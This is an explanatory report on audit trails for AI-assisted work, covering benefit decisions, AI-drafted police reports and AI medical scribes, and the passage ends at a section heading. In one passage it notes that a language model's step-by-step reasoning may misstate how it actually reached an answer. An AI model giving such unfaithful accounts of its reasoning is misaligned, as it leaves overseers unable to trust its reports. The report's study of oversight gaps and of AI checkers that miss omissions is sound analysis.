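# Audit Trails for High-Stakes AI-Assisted Work: Omissions, Unrecorded Decisions and Checks on Process

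## What an audit trail records, and why higher stakes justify a fuller one

An audit trail is a chronological record that lets someone who was not there reconstruct what people and systems did, when, and on what basis. The term comes from accounting, where an auditor follows a figure in the books back to the invoice behind it. Police forces, hospitals, welfare agencies, banks and law firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft or summarise documents that other people rely on. This has made a usable trail harder to keep, because the person who signs a report may not have written most of it, and the person who decides a case may have read only a machine's summary of the file.

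TechTarget, a trade publisher on business software, uses hiring to illustrate the difficulty. A software tool interviews a candidate, then summarises and scores the answers. A recruiter makes the final choice, but works from material the software selected. An ordinary system log shows whether the recruiter approved or rejected the candidate, but not what the candidate said or what the summary omitted.

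### Four records of one refused claim

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. An AI tool summarises her sixty-page file and recommends refusal on the ground that she can do seated work. The summary leaves out a letter on page 41 in which her surgeon states that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. This is an omission, meaning that material information in the source is missing from the document on which the decision rests. A caseworker makes a small edit to the summary and signs the refusal. Eight months later the claimant appeals, and a reviewer who has met neither her nor the caseworker has to work out what happened.

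The agency's computers will almost certainly hold an event log, an automatic list of actions with times and user names. It might show that the tool produced the summary at 14:02, that the caseworker's account opened it at 14:05 and that the same account signed the refusal at 14:11. The reviewer learns the order of events and whose account acted. Six minutes is not long for sixty pages, which is a reason to look further. But an event log usually doesn't include content. The reviewer cannot tell whether the summary mentioned the surgeon, or whether the caseworker spent those six minutes reading the letter.

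A retained draft is the AI's original output, kept unedited. Comparing it with the final document shows the reviewer who wrote what. Here, the tool wrote the sentence about seated work, and the caseworker deleted a line about a missed appointment. (An Arizona court that issued a release order could not separate the AI's writing from the officer's in an AI-drafted police report.) The comparison will not reveal the surgeon's letter, because neither version contains it. To find that omission, the reviewer has to check the draft against the source file as it stood on the day. Even then, the draft does not show whether the caseworker knew the letter existed.

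The decision record covers that. It states who decided, on which evidence, and what they accepted, changed or rejected. TechTarget calls it a "decision trail" and includes in it the evidence available, the material the human reviewer actually saw, the rule that applied and the owner of the final decision. In the invented case, it would show that the caseworker opened the summary and a letter from the employer, did not open the surgeon's letter, struck out the missed appointment and accepted the recommendation. The reviewer can now see that the evidence was in the file, the tool left it out, and the caseworker, the only person in a position to notice, missed the omission. The record would not show why she thought the summary was enough.

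A reasoning record gives the reasons for a decision. A single line might be enough, such as "Employer confirms a seated post; no medical evidence against seated work." The second half of that line is false, and the reviewer can see how the false belief led to the refusal. It is harder to establish whether the line states the caseworker's real reason. People can write a tidy justification for something they decided out of habit, and the step-by-step text that language models write before they answer may similarly misstate how they reached the answer.

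The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) advises Australian government agencies to use systems that automatically generate a trail of the whole decision path. The trail should record who created a document, who changed it, what they changed, who viewed it where privacy or commercial confidence is at issue, and who made the final decision, each with a time and date. Where the law leaves room for judgment, the system should also store the decision-maker's deliberations. Staff should not be able to alter this trail, which the guide keeps separate from the statement of reasons sent to the claimant. They may edit the statement into plain English and leave out the detailed arithmetic, but the agency should be able to produce the arithmetic on request.

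Shabad (2026) argues in *The three-year test*, an opinion article for company boards, that a system can log every input and output and still leave open who understood the decision and who accepted responsibility for it. Shabad's test is whether a senior leader could defend, without documents, the reasoning behind a major decision made three years ago. This is surely too much to ask of a caseworker who handles thousands of files, who would need the documents. But the underlying point still applies to her, because her signature on a decision record doesn't show how much she understood.

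### Records made at the time, and results that happen to be right

Suppose the caseworker did not record her reasons, and the reviewer asks for them after the appeal. By then she has read the surgeon's letter, knows that the claimant is contesting the refusal, and can guess which explanation would look best. Even if she is honest, she may misremember her reasons. A record she makes while doing the work is free of this hindsight. It also shows what she did not know at the time, which nobody can reliably recover later.

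Danske Bank, which was at the centre of a money-laundering scandal that broke in 2018, shows how poor records can affect a whole institution. Shabad recounts that the Danish financial regulator found the bank had not sufficiently documented its decision-making. Its two boards could not answer a number of the regulator's questions and instead referred to the need for further internal investigations. Shabad reads this as a failure of understanding that no system log would have cured. But the finding concerned documents, so it also supports the view that directors who have no record from the time must investigate their own past before they can explain it.

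The reviewer of the benefit claim also has to judge separately whether the agency carried out the required steps (process compliance), such as having a human read the medical evidence, and whether the refusal was correct, because each is only weak evidence of the other. A later examination might find that the claimant can sit all day, in which case the refusal was right but the process was still defective. Or the caseworker might have read every page carefully and still reached the wrong result because the surgeon had mixed up two patients.

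An audit trail should record process as well as results, because an agency that decides claims seldom learns whether its decisions were right. It discovers its mistakes mostly through appeals, and it never hears from the wrongly refused claimants who give up. A shortcut that did no harm in one file will do harm in another, and a record of process lets a reviewer find the shortcut before that happens.

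### What a record is worth

Records cost money, so an agency needs some way of deciding how much of this to keep. A simple expected-value calculation gives a first answer. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong and L the loss if the error stands. Without the record, someone catches an error with probability d0. With the record, the probability is d1. Catching the error late rescues only part of the loss, because some harm has already happened, so let s be the share still avoidable. The expected loss per decision is then p × L × (1 − d0 × s) without the record and p × L × (1 − d1 × s) with it. The record is worth the difference between the two:

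**p × (d1 − d0) × s × L**

If this exceeds the cost of the record per decision, the record is worth keeping.

In an illustrative case, decisions are wrong 2% of the time, a $2 record raises the chance of catching an error from 0.3 to 0.7, and half the loss is still avoidable when an error is caught. The record then saves an average of 0.4% of the potential loss per decision (0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.004). When the potential loss is $50, the record is worth $0.20, a tenth of its cost. When the potential loss is $50,000, the same record is worth $200, a hundred times its cost. It breaks even at a potential loss of $500.

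The same calculation applies to each additional layer. An agency that has an event log should ask how much keeping a draft as well would raise the chance of detection, and compare that gain with the added cost of keeping and reading the draft. If nobody reads the record, d1 equals d0 and the record has no value, however high the stakes.

One older laboratory result suggests that d0 can be very low for omissions when people work with automated tools. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events needing a response, but it stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, about 41%, although they knew that the aid was imperfect and that their other instruments were always accurate. Students without it missed 0.18, or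 3%. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without adequate checking.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it, but their remaining mistakes were in places where they had stopped looking. An alarm in a flight simulator is very different from a language model summarising a medical file, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but one would fear an effect in the same direction in the case of the surgeon's letter.

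American constitutional law uses a test much like this formula. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing at which he could present evidence. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the administrative burden. These correspond roughly to L, to p and the gain in detection, and to cost. The Court ruled that a hearing after the cut-off was enough. It also said that typical cases, not rare exceptions, should determine the procedure. The same reasoning applies to records, because an agency must create them before anyone knows which decisions will turn out badly.

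The case also shows how hard the inputs are to measure. The two sides offered the Court reversal rates between 3.3% and 58.6% as measures of error in the same system. The highest rate covered only decisions that claimants had appealed after an internal reconsideration. The overall rate for all denials was 12.2%, which fell to 3.3% when the government's side excluded reversals made at reconsideration. In the illustration above, using the lowest rate as p gives a break-even loss of about $300, and using the highest gives about $17. None of these rates is a true measure of p, because reversal rates miss errors that nobody caught and include cases that claimants won with new evidence.

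The justices disagreed about the avoidable share s. The majority reasoned that a claimant who finally won would receive full back pay, so the only real injury was the interruption, although it acknowledged that the wait exceeded a year. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the interruption had reportedly led to foreclosure on the Eldridge family's home and the loss of their furniture, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed. Back pay would not return the home, so the value of a record depends heavily on how early it is used. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that a decision-maker can sometimes use the trail to check a determination before finalising it, and at that point s is close to 1.

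The formula leaves out three things. It treats each decision separately, but one fault in an automated system can spoil thousands of them. If the tool routinely drops surgeons' letters, an agency that kept the drafts can use one discovered error to search for the others, which makes the record worth far more than its contribution to a single file. The formula also gives no weight to the claimant's right to contest the decision. She has an interest in knowing and answering the case against her even if she would lose, and she cannot do so without some record of the grounds. Finally, the formula holds p constant, although people make fewer mistakes when they know that someone may check their work.

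### Whether accountability for process makes people more careful

Psychologists have been testing that last assumption for decades. They distinguish process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for whether it turned out well. Audit trails mostly serve process accountability.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, depending on the conditions. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, people must believe that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Psychologists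 call this "predecisional accountability". A caseworker who knows before she decides that a reviewer may read her reasons is at least partly in that position, whereas one who writes her reasons for an appeal is defending a decision she has already made.

Laboratory studies have tended to favour process accountability over outcome accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list experiments in which people who had to explain their process were less inclined to keep putting money into failing investments, gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched for information more thoroughly. They give two reasons for caution. First, experimenters usually hid what they would regard as a good process, and people who cannot guess what the evaluator wants tend to think broadly and even-handedly. Real organisations publish their procedures, so staff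 may conform to them, including the bad ones. Second, the experimenters tended to offer the process group a respectful interview and the outcome group a cash bonus, which may explain part of the result.

The effect of process accountability also depends on the type of task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga ran three studies in which people made predictions from several cues. Process accountability improved judgment when each cue could be weighed separately, but not in more complex tasks where the cues had to be read as a pattern. The benefit claim seems closer to the complex tasks, because the surgeon's letter changes what the employer's letter means.

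The longest test had the opposite result from the early laboratory work. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their process, their accuracy or both equally. Half of the process score came from countable behaviour, such as the number of links in a written justification. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the justifications were. The researchers measured accuracy with a Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. The pooled forecasts scored 0.277 for the group accountable for accuracy, 0.297 for the group accountable for both and 0.330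 for the group accountable for process.

On a separate platform, forecasters with no accountability did even worse, scoring 0.411, compared with 0.282 for a group accountable for outcomes. Chang and colleagues caution that these two groups were not well matched. Process accountability did have one clear advantage. People who read the process group's justifications improved their own forecasts more, so written reasons can help colleagues even if they do little for the writer.

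The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever a question resolved, about three times a month. Caseworkers at a benefits agency get no comparable feedback, because most refusals are never shown to be right or wrong. The finding therefore does not justify dropping the agency's records and judging staff on results. The hybrid arrangement seems a reasonable compromise where the truth does come out in time.

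Evidence from working professionals is thinner. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights with automated aids. Telling some of them they would be accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots: those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so this does not show that an agency could make people feel accountable by issuing a rule. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, had 42 loan officers at one bank choose between fictional borrowers, and told some to decide as if they would have to defend the choice to a credit committee. There was weak evidence that these officers looked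 at more of the information, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

This evidence does not justify assuming that a record-keeping rule alone will lower the error rate. The main argument for fuller records has to be that they help people catch errors and help the claimant contest them.

### The case against fuller records

Privacy is the most direct objection to a fuller trail. A complete record of the refused claim would include the surgeon's letter, the AI's draft with the claimant's diagnosis, the caseworker's comments on her credibility, and perhaps several intermediate versions. A thief could steal any of these copies, or a curious employee could read them. In one guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman asks agencies both to keep a comprehensive trail and to collect only the minimum personal information that a defined purpose requires. An agency can ease the conflict by restricting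 access, logging who opens the file and setting a retention period, which is how long it must keep a record before deleting it. But if that period ends before the claimant's time to appeal does, the agency may delete a record she still needs.

The cost of keeping records is a more serious objection when it is added up across many files. On the earlier figures, an agency that makes a million $50 decisions a year would spend $2 million on records to prevent $200,000 in losses. The U.S. Supreme Court made a related point in *Eldridge*, that money spent on protecting people who are probably not entitled to a benefit may come at the expense of those who are. The formula already accounts for this and supports a graded system, with a bare event log for trivial decisions and the full set of records for those that could deprive someone of their home or liberty.

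People may also write differently when they expect an unfriendly reader. Patil and colleagues describe how process accountability can become a ritual in which employees follow the accepted procedure and then use it to excuse poor results. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown simulated a meeting with staff from several advertising agencies and found that accountability could push them towards information that was acceptable to the people they answered to but not always the most accurate. Hall's (2015) review of accountability research lists wasted resources and flawed performance appraisals among the side effects. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) similarly warns spy agencies and calls for controlled field trials before anyone imposes new accountability schemes.

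For a caseworker, defensive writing might mean pasting "I have considered all the medical evidence" into every file. A reviewer who believes the sentence will stop looking, so d1 falls. Records that a system captures automatically, such as the list of documents she opened, are less prone to this problem than reasons she writes herself. That is an argument for keeping both and checking one against the other.

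The last objection is that records could be used against the organisation in litigation, though there is more argument than evidence on this point. A retained draft that contains an embarrassing mistake, or a log showing a six-minute review, may reach the claimant's lawyer, and an organisation may reasonably prefer not to create such material. TechTarget, which favours decision trails, also says that the aim is not to turn every AI output into "a courtroom exhibit". But a wrongly refused claimant needs that same log as proof, and the money the agency pays her is part of the loss the record was supposed to prevent. An agency that counts this payment as a cost of record-keeping will keep fewer records than the people it decides about would want, with the largest shortfall where the stakes are highest.

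## AI-drafted police reports: the court that could not tell who wrote what

In November 2026 a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a drink-driving suspect because it could not tell how much of the arrest report an AI tool had written. According to ABC15, a Phoenix television station, the state trooper described in the report a car doing over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone, a driver with bloodshot eyes who smelled of alcohol, several open containers on the passenger floor, and a roadside eye test on which the driver showed all six signs of intoxication. The report ended with a notice that the trooper had used software from Truleo, a company that sells AI tools to police, and that every fact came from the officer's own account.

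The hearing was about probable cause, the reasonable grounds a court needs to keep holding someone. At that stage, the officer's written narrative may be nearly all the court has. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel, the judicial officer in the case, noted that the papers did not include the original account the notice mentioned. He also did not know what the AI had contributed, and wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether the officer or the software had written the observations. *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* (Pereira and Watts) reports that Fenzel said the case could still go forward. Charges followed, and an arraignment was scheduled for 12 November.

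The order may have been too strict, because an officer who signs a statement is responsible for it, whoever chose the words. The trooper's department also told Pereira and Watts that its policy requires troopers to check every draft against body-camera footage and supervisors to review every report. But the commissioner had no record showing that anyone had followed that policy in this case.

Fenzel was more lenient in another case later that month. Police in Gilbert, a town in the same county, had arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance, and the officer's narrative carried a notice that Draft One, a tool from the body-camera company Axon, had generated it. ABC15 reports that Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, because the narrative did not show that the alleged victim had reason to fear imminent injury, not because Draft One had generated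 it. He found probable cause for the misdemeanours, but noted that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he knew so little about the AI's part in the drafting. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county raising the issue.

Two days before the Gilbert arrest, county prosecutors had sent police agencies a model notice, though they admitted they did not know exactly what judges wanted. In it, the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that the officer supplied all the facts. This is more informative than the Truleo notice, but a court still has to rely on the officer's word. An officer who used Draft One could hardly sign the model notice truthfully, because that tool takes most of its facts from a recording.

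### From body-camera audio to signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026, revised 18 May) describes how a report is drafted. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can open Draft One, select one or more recordings, and enter the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The software suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and the officer can type or dictate answers and further notes. A language model then combines the transcript and the notes into a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words, by default in the first person.

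The model works only from words, not from the video. A smell of alcohol or a raised fist can enter the draft only if someone mentioned it aloud, the officer added it in the notes, or the model made it up. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see while still at the scene. If the audio lacks something the report needs, the draft may contain a bracketed placeholder that the officer must deal with before submitting.

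The officer next inserts the draft into an editing window, corrects it, and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it matches their recollection. If the department uses Axon's records system, the report then goes to a supervisor. If it uses another company's system, the officer copies and pastes the text into that system. Until then, the text exists only in a browser tab, and closing the tab deletes it.

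An officer can copy up to 250 characters at a time, to a total of half the draft, before the system asks for a signature. A default permission creates a larger problem. When an administrator sets up a new type of user, those users can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot watch the footage, so they cannot check a draft against the video unless the administrator changes the setting.

Axon also blocks Draft One by default for felonies and for any incident that ended in an arrest, but departments can lift the block. Gilbert presumably did, since its case involved a felony and an arrest.

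### What the logs held in July 2025

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports, examined Axon's Draft One in July 2025 using public records and the company's manuals. EFF found that the logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, when the officer signed the statement, and when someone changed the settings. The logs didn't include the draft or the officer's edits, so nobody could use them to work out who had written a given sentence.

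Many departments could not identify which of their reports had involved AI. When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for a list, they replied that such reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a notice in the text of each report and staff could search for the words "draft one". Lafayette's reports had no such notice. According to emails in Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025), Axon had added a notice by default in May 2024 and told the Lafayette police that they could easily turn it off, which they did.

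Axon had better information about the use of Draft One than its customers did. In 2024 the police in Frederick, Colorado, were struggling to find their AI-assisted reports for a journalist. An Axon employee first told them to go through each user's log, then mentioned that the company tracked such reports internally and exported the data for them. The May 2026 guide describes a report that shows Draft One use across a department, so this weakness seems at least partly fixed.

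Axon deliberately chose not to store the original drafts. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who told a discussion panel that this was because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Not storing the drafts leaves Axon's customers with less to disclose in criminal cases, where the defence may be entitled to see such material. A discrepancy between the draft and the final report could help the defendant.

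Another Axon executive defended the practice by comparing it with ordinary word processing, where nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF answered that a word-processed report has one author, while Draft One involves two parties, since the software produces one document and the officer turns it into another. The comparison seems fair for the officer's own edits, but it is much weaker for the first draft, because a system that was not at the scene wrote that text, and the officer who signs it may later have to explain it in court. EFF also points out in a later article that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could say "the AI wrote that", and without the draft this would be hard to disprove.

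Even before AI, police reports were not purely the officer's own prose. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that officers have long reused stock paragraphs and changed only the names and dates. One department that tried Draft One found it hard to tell the AI's text from reports produced the usual way, because officers mixed the two. A defence lawyer can learn to recognise stock text because it is the same from case to case, but a language model writes a new narrative each time, and an invented detail in it may look just like a real observation.

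### California's rule and Axon's settings

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, was written to address this problem. It requires an agency to keep "the first draft created" for as long as it keeps the official report, and it defines a first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces this enacted text, which matches section 13663 of the California Penal Code. Summaries of the law disagree about what it requires. LCW, a law firm, told clients that agencies must keep all drafts and record who made edits. An earlier version of the bill did cover all drafts.

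The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report. The report must name the AI program and include a prominent sentence saying that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must sign the report to confirm that the facts are true. A draft does not count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder to treat an AI's mistake as something the officer said.

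When Governor Newsom signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it was then designed, could not meet the requirement to keep the first draft. Axon responded with a retention feature, which its guide describes as support for new legislation. The feature is off by default so that agencies can update their policies first.

| Record | What California requires | What Draft One keeps (May 2026) |
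|---|---|---|
| The AI's unedited first draft | Yes, as long as the official report | Only if the agency turns retention on |
| Edited versions before the final report | No | No |
| What the officer typed or narrated for the draft | No | No, only the fact that the officer provided something |
| Who used the AI | Yes | Yes |
| Which footage the AI used | Yes, if any | Yes |

With retention on, a court could compare the draft with the signed report and see what the officer changed. That would have answered only part of the Arizona commissioner's question, because anything the officer added before the draft was generated is not saved. If the draft says that the driver smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions a smell on the recording, the court could not tell from the saved records whether the officer typed it in or the model invented it. A lawyer reading the phrase literally might also ask whether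 a draft that includes the officer's notes is "produced solely" by AI.

Another setting deletes each saved draft when the retention period for its footage ends. A California agency that keeps reports longer than footage would break the law by using this setting, and Axon's guide warns agencies with such policies to leave it off. Section 13663 requires the audit trail to identify the footage but does not itself require the agency to keep it. Once the footage is gone, a reviewer can still compare the draft with the report but cannot find what both left out.

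Utah's law is weaker. It requires a notice and a certificate that the author checked the record for accuracy, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* EFF's comparison of the two states mentions a duty to keep drafts only in California.

### Checks on whether officers read the draft

Axon offers departments two optional tests of whether officers read the reports they sign. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. The guide's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes one from Warren, Michigan, in which a suspect is cleared by an alibi "involving a time loop".

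These sentences can catch an officer who reads nothing, but the errors that matter look quite different, and someone skimming for them would miss the following two. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. A prosecutor in King County, Washington, quoted in Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025), described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

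Draft One sometimes makes absurd errors of its own. Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated* that a microphone in Heber City, Utah, picked up a Disney film, so Draft One wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The officer caught the error. A better test would plant believable errors, such as a wrong street or a reversed answer. The software would have a record of where it put them, so it could still block the report if the officer missed one. It could also log how often officers missed them, which would give the department a measured detection rate instead of a signature.

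The other test requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, which can be set from 10% to 40%. For a 400-word draft, the lowest setting means 40 words. Moving words, deleting them and filling in placeholders all count as changes. An officer can therefore pass without checking any facts, while one who receives an accurate draft has to make pointless edits. Departments can also recommend the minimum instead of requiring it. Warren requires 10%, and its police commissioner accepted that AI was doing most of the writing.

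Few departments seem to want either test. Mother Jones found that the agencies whose records it obtained had almost all turned them off. According to Route Fifty, Axon's chief executive said at the product's launch webinar that most agencies would not use the planted errors. In Phoenix, by contrast, a city councilwoman told ABC15 that every draft in a pilot running to the end of 2026 contains an intentional error, which she presented as the safeguard against officers simply ticking a box. The pilot will measure overtime, response times and the time officers spend writing, but the published list of measures does not include errors in the reports.

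The remaining check is the officer's signature, which makes the officer responsible if the report turns out to be false. It is doubtful that signing makes officers more careful, since telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference in the simulator study. EFF found that a software bug had let officers get around Axon's safeguards at least three times.

Automation bias makes all of these checks less reliable. Police1 reports that Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told a 2026 conference that an officer may check the first few drafts closely, then stop checking after dozens of good ones. Similarly, students with an automated aid in the flight-task experiment often missed events that the aid did not flag. A draft built from audio omits everything that nobody said aloud. The officer could fill these gaps from memory, but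 has little reason to look for them when the draft is fluent and seems complete.

### Whether officers save time, and whether supervisors notice

The main selling point of these tools is the time they save, but much of that saving should disappear if officers check the drafts carefully. According to EFF, police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial for this reason.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether Draft One saves time. It reports a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, in which 42 patrol officers used Draft One and 43 wrote reports as usual. The researchers used the department's records system to measure the time between opening and submitting each report. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference between the groups, although Axon's publicity had quoted an officer who claimed a saving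 of 82%.

The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report, but its standard error was 40 minutes, so on its own it is too imprecise to show whether the tool saved time. A few reports that stayed open for very long periods probably had an outsized effect on it. When the researchers left out the longest 5%, the AI group took 2.9 minutes longer, with a standard error of 3.5 minutes, on reports that took about 47 minutes without AI. That result is consistent with an average saving of about four minutes at most, far less than 82%. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect. The trial covered only one department and an early version of the tool, and the measured time included data entry that Draft One does not do.

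Officers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether these tools save time. Adams said on *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the forensic research podcast Just Science, that about half of the officers who used the tool believed it had saved them time. This is a reason to be cautious about testimonials like that of the Heber City officer who credits a rival product with saving six to eight hours a week. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that opposes the technology, quotes Adams on a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, in which another AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

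Both the Arizona state police and Gilbert rely on a supervisor as the last check. Adams and other researchers tested how well this check works in a further experiment. They recruited 92 officers of sergeant rank or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of nearly 22 years, and collected 354 evaluations of 80 reports. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports had been written with the help of Draft One, and the reviewers did not know which.

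They could not tell which reports were AI-assisted. Their score for sorting them from the others was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete and less accurate, with accuracy ratings dropping from about the 50th to the 36th percentile by Adams's account. But they approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

The accuracy result is suggestive at best. Its p-value was 0.038, and the researchers looked at six ratings. Six independent tests would have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one result that strong by luck. All six ratings leaned against the AI, but a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several counts. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not whether it matched the footage. By contrast, the sheriff's office in Kent County, Michigan,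 told WXYZ that prosecutors like the AI-assisted reports and find them more thorough.

The ACLU takes the lower ratings to mean that experienced police managers are not fooled. That seems too generous, since they approved the AI-assisted reports just as often. Their failure to spot AI authorship is less worrying, because supervisors don't normally have to guess. But if an officer leaves out the notice, the supervisor is unlikely to detect the omission.

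### Whether disclosure rewards concealment

The Arizona trooper disclosed the use of AI, and the court released the suspect. Lafayette turned off its AI disclosure notice, and a police captain there wrote that he could "almost guarantee" that AI-assisted reports had been used in plea deals, according to Mother Jones. A court could question the AI's role in such a case only if it learned about the AI some other way. An officer comparing the two might conclude that disclosing AI use is riskier than leaving it out.

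Concealed use may come to light by accident. Fortune (2025) reports that a federal judge, in an opinion on immigration enforcement in Chicago, noted body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report from a brief description and several images. She wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain inaccuracies in their reports. She might never have known about it if the camera had been off. A retention setting in Draft One would not have captured the agent's draft, because ChatGPT is a public service outside the department's systems.

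The incentive to hide AI use is weaker than this comparison suggests. Only one commissioner in Maricopa County is known to have discounted reports in this way, and the drink-driving case went ahead. An officer caught hiding AI use could lose credibility as a witness, which can end a police career. California and Utah require the notice by law. The Arizona orders are only weeks old, so it is too early to know how officers will respond. Still, detection is rare enough that an officer under pressure might hide AI use anyway. Outright bans may strengthen the incentive. Prosecutors in King County refuse AI-assisted narratives, so an officer there has even more to lose by admitting to one.

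A retained draft lets an honest officer give the court a document instead of an assurance. It also makes concealment within the department's own software harder, provided that the system saves the draft automatically and the officer cannot delete it. Draft One's notice alone does not meet that standard because officers can delete it from the text before submitting, although the log will still show that they used the tool.

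The easiest improvement may be to save what the officer says before the AI writes anything. Adams recommended on Just Science that officers start with their own outline, notes or spoken account and then edit every sentence of the draft, because people remember what they write better than what they review. Those notes would also be a contemporaneous record of the officer's own account, which the Arizona commissioner said was missing. Draft One already collects them, but in its guide Axon tells officers to think of them as a memo "for your eyes only", and the system does not store them.

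## AI medical scribes: what goes missing between the consultation and the note

An AI medical scribe does for a doctor roughly what Draft One does for a police officer. It turns the audio of an encounter into a document that a professional checks and signs, and that other people later rely on. Doctors have adopted these tools quickly. Will Falk, a health consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), puts the share of Canadian physicians using one at 28%. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that a single national programme in Canada had supported more than 11.5 million patient visits by June 2026.

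### From speech to signed record

An AI scribe captures the consultation through a microphone, and speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. According to the New Brunswick Medical Society's *AI Scribe Toolkit* (2025), further AI models then interpret the dialogue and its medical terms. The output is a structured note, typically with headings for the patient's account, the examination, the diagnosis and the plan. The doctor reads the draft, edits it and signs it into the patient's record.

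As with Draft One, the audio misses anything that nobody says aloud, such as a visible rash. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video to the audio removed almost all omissions.

Details can also be lost in transcription. Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician interviewed in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), had a patient who took two alcoholic drinks a week, but the AI scribe wrote that the patient abstained. Haque corrected the note. If he had missed the error, a plausible but false statement would have replaced the patient's drinking history.

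The language model that writes the note also chooses what to keep. One product that Fox and colleagues tested often left out diagnoses that the doctor had stated aloud. In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the resulting advice and not the diagnosis. The product left out diagnoses in both of its note formats, so the cause looks more like a design fault than chance.

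The doctor's review is the last chance to restore a missing fact. A doctor who is busy, or has since seen six more patients, may not remember that fact.

### Why a missing fact is harder to see

A reviewer can sometimes catch a fabrication from the note alone. Two of the three products in the census by Fox and colleagues wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that an omission leaves no false sentence for the doctor to question. To find one, the reviewer has to recall the conversation or reread the transcript, then work out what the note should have contained.

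AI models that check notes have the same difficulty, even when given the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the census, tested them on notes with known faults. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at separating clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact had been removed.

Turning the search for omissions into a checklist helped, but most still went undetected. One method lists the facts in the transcript, looks for each in the note, and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

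A doctor who was in the room may do better than these models, but none of the four studies discussed below measured how many omissions a signing doctor catches. That is a serious gap, because nearly every defence of AI medical scribes relies on the doctor's review.

### What Ontario tested before approving 20 products

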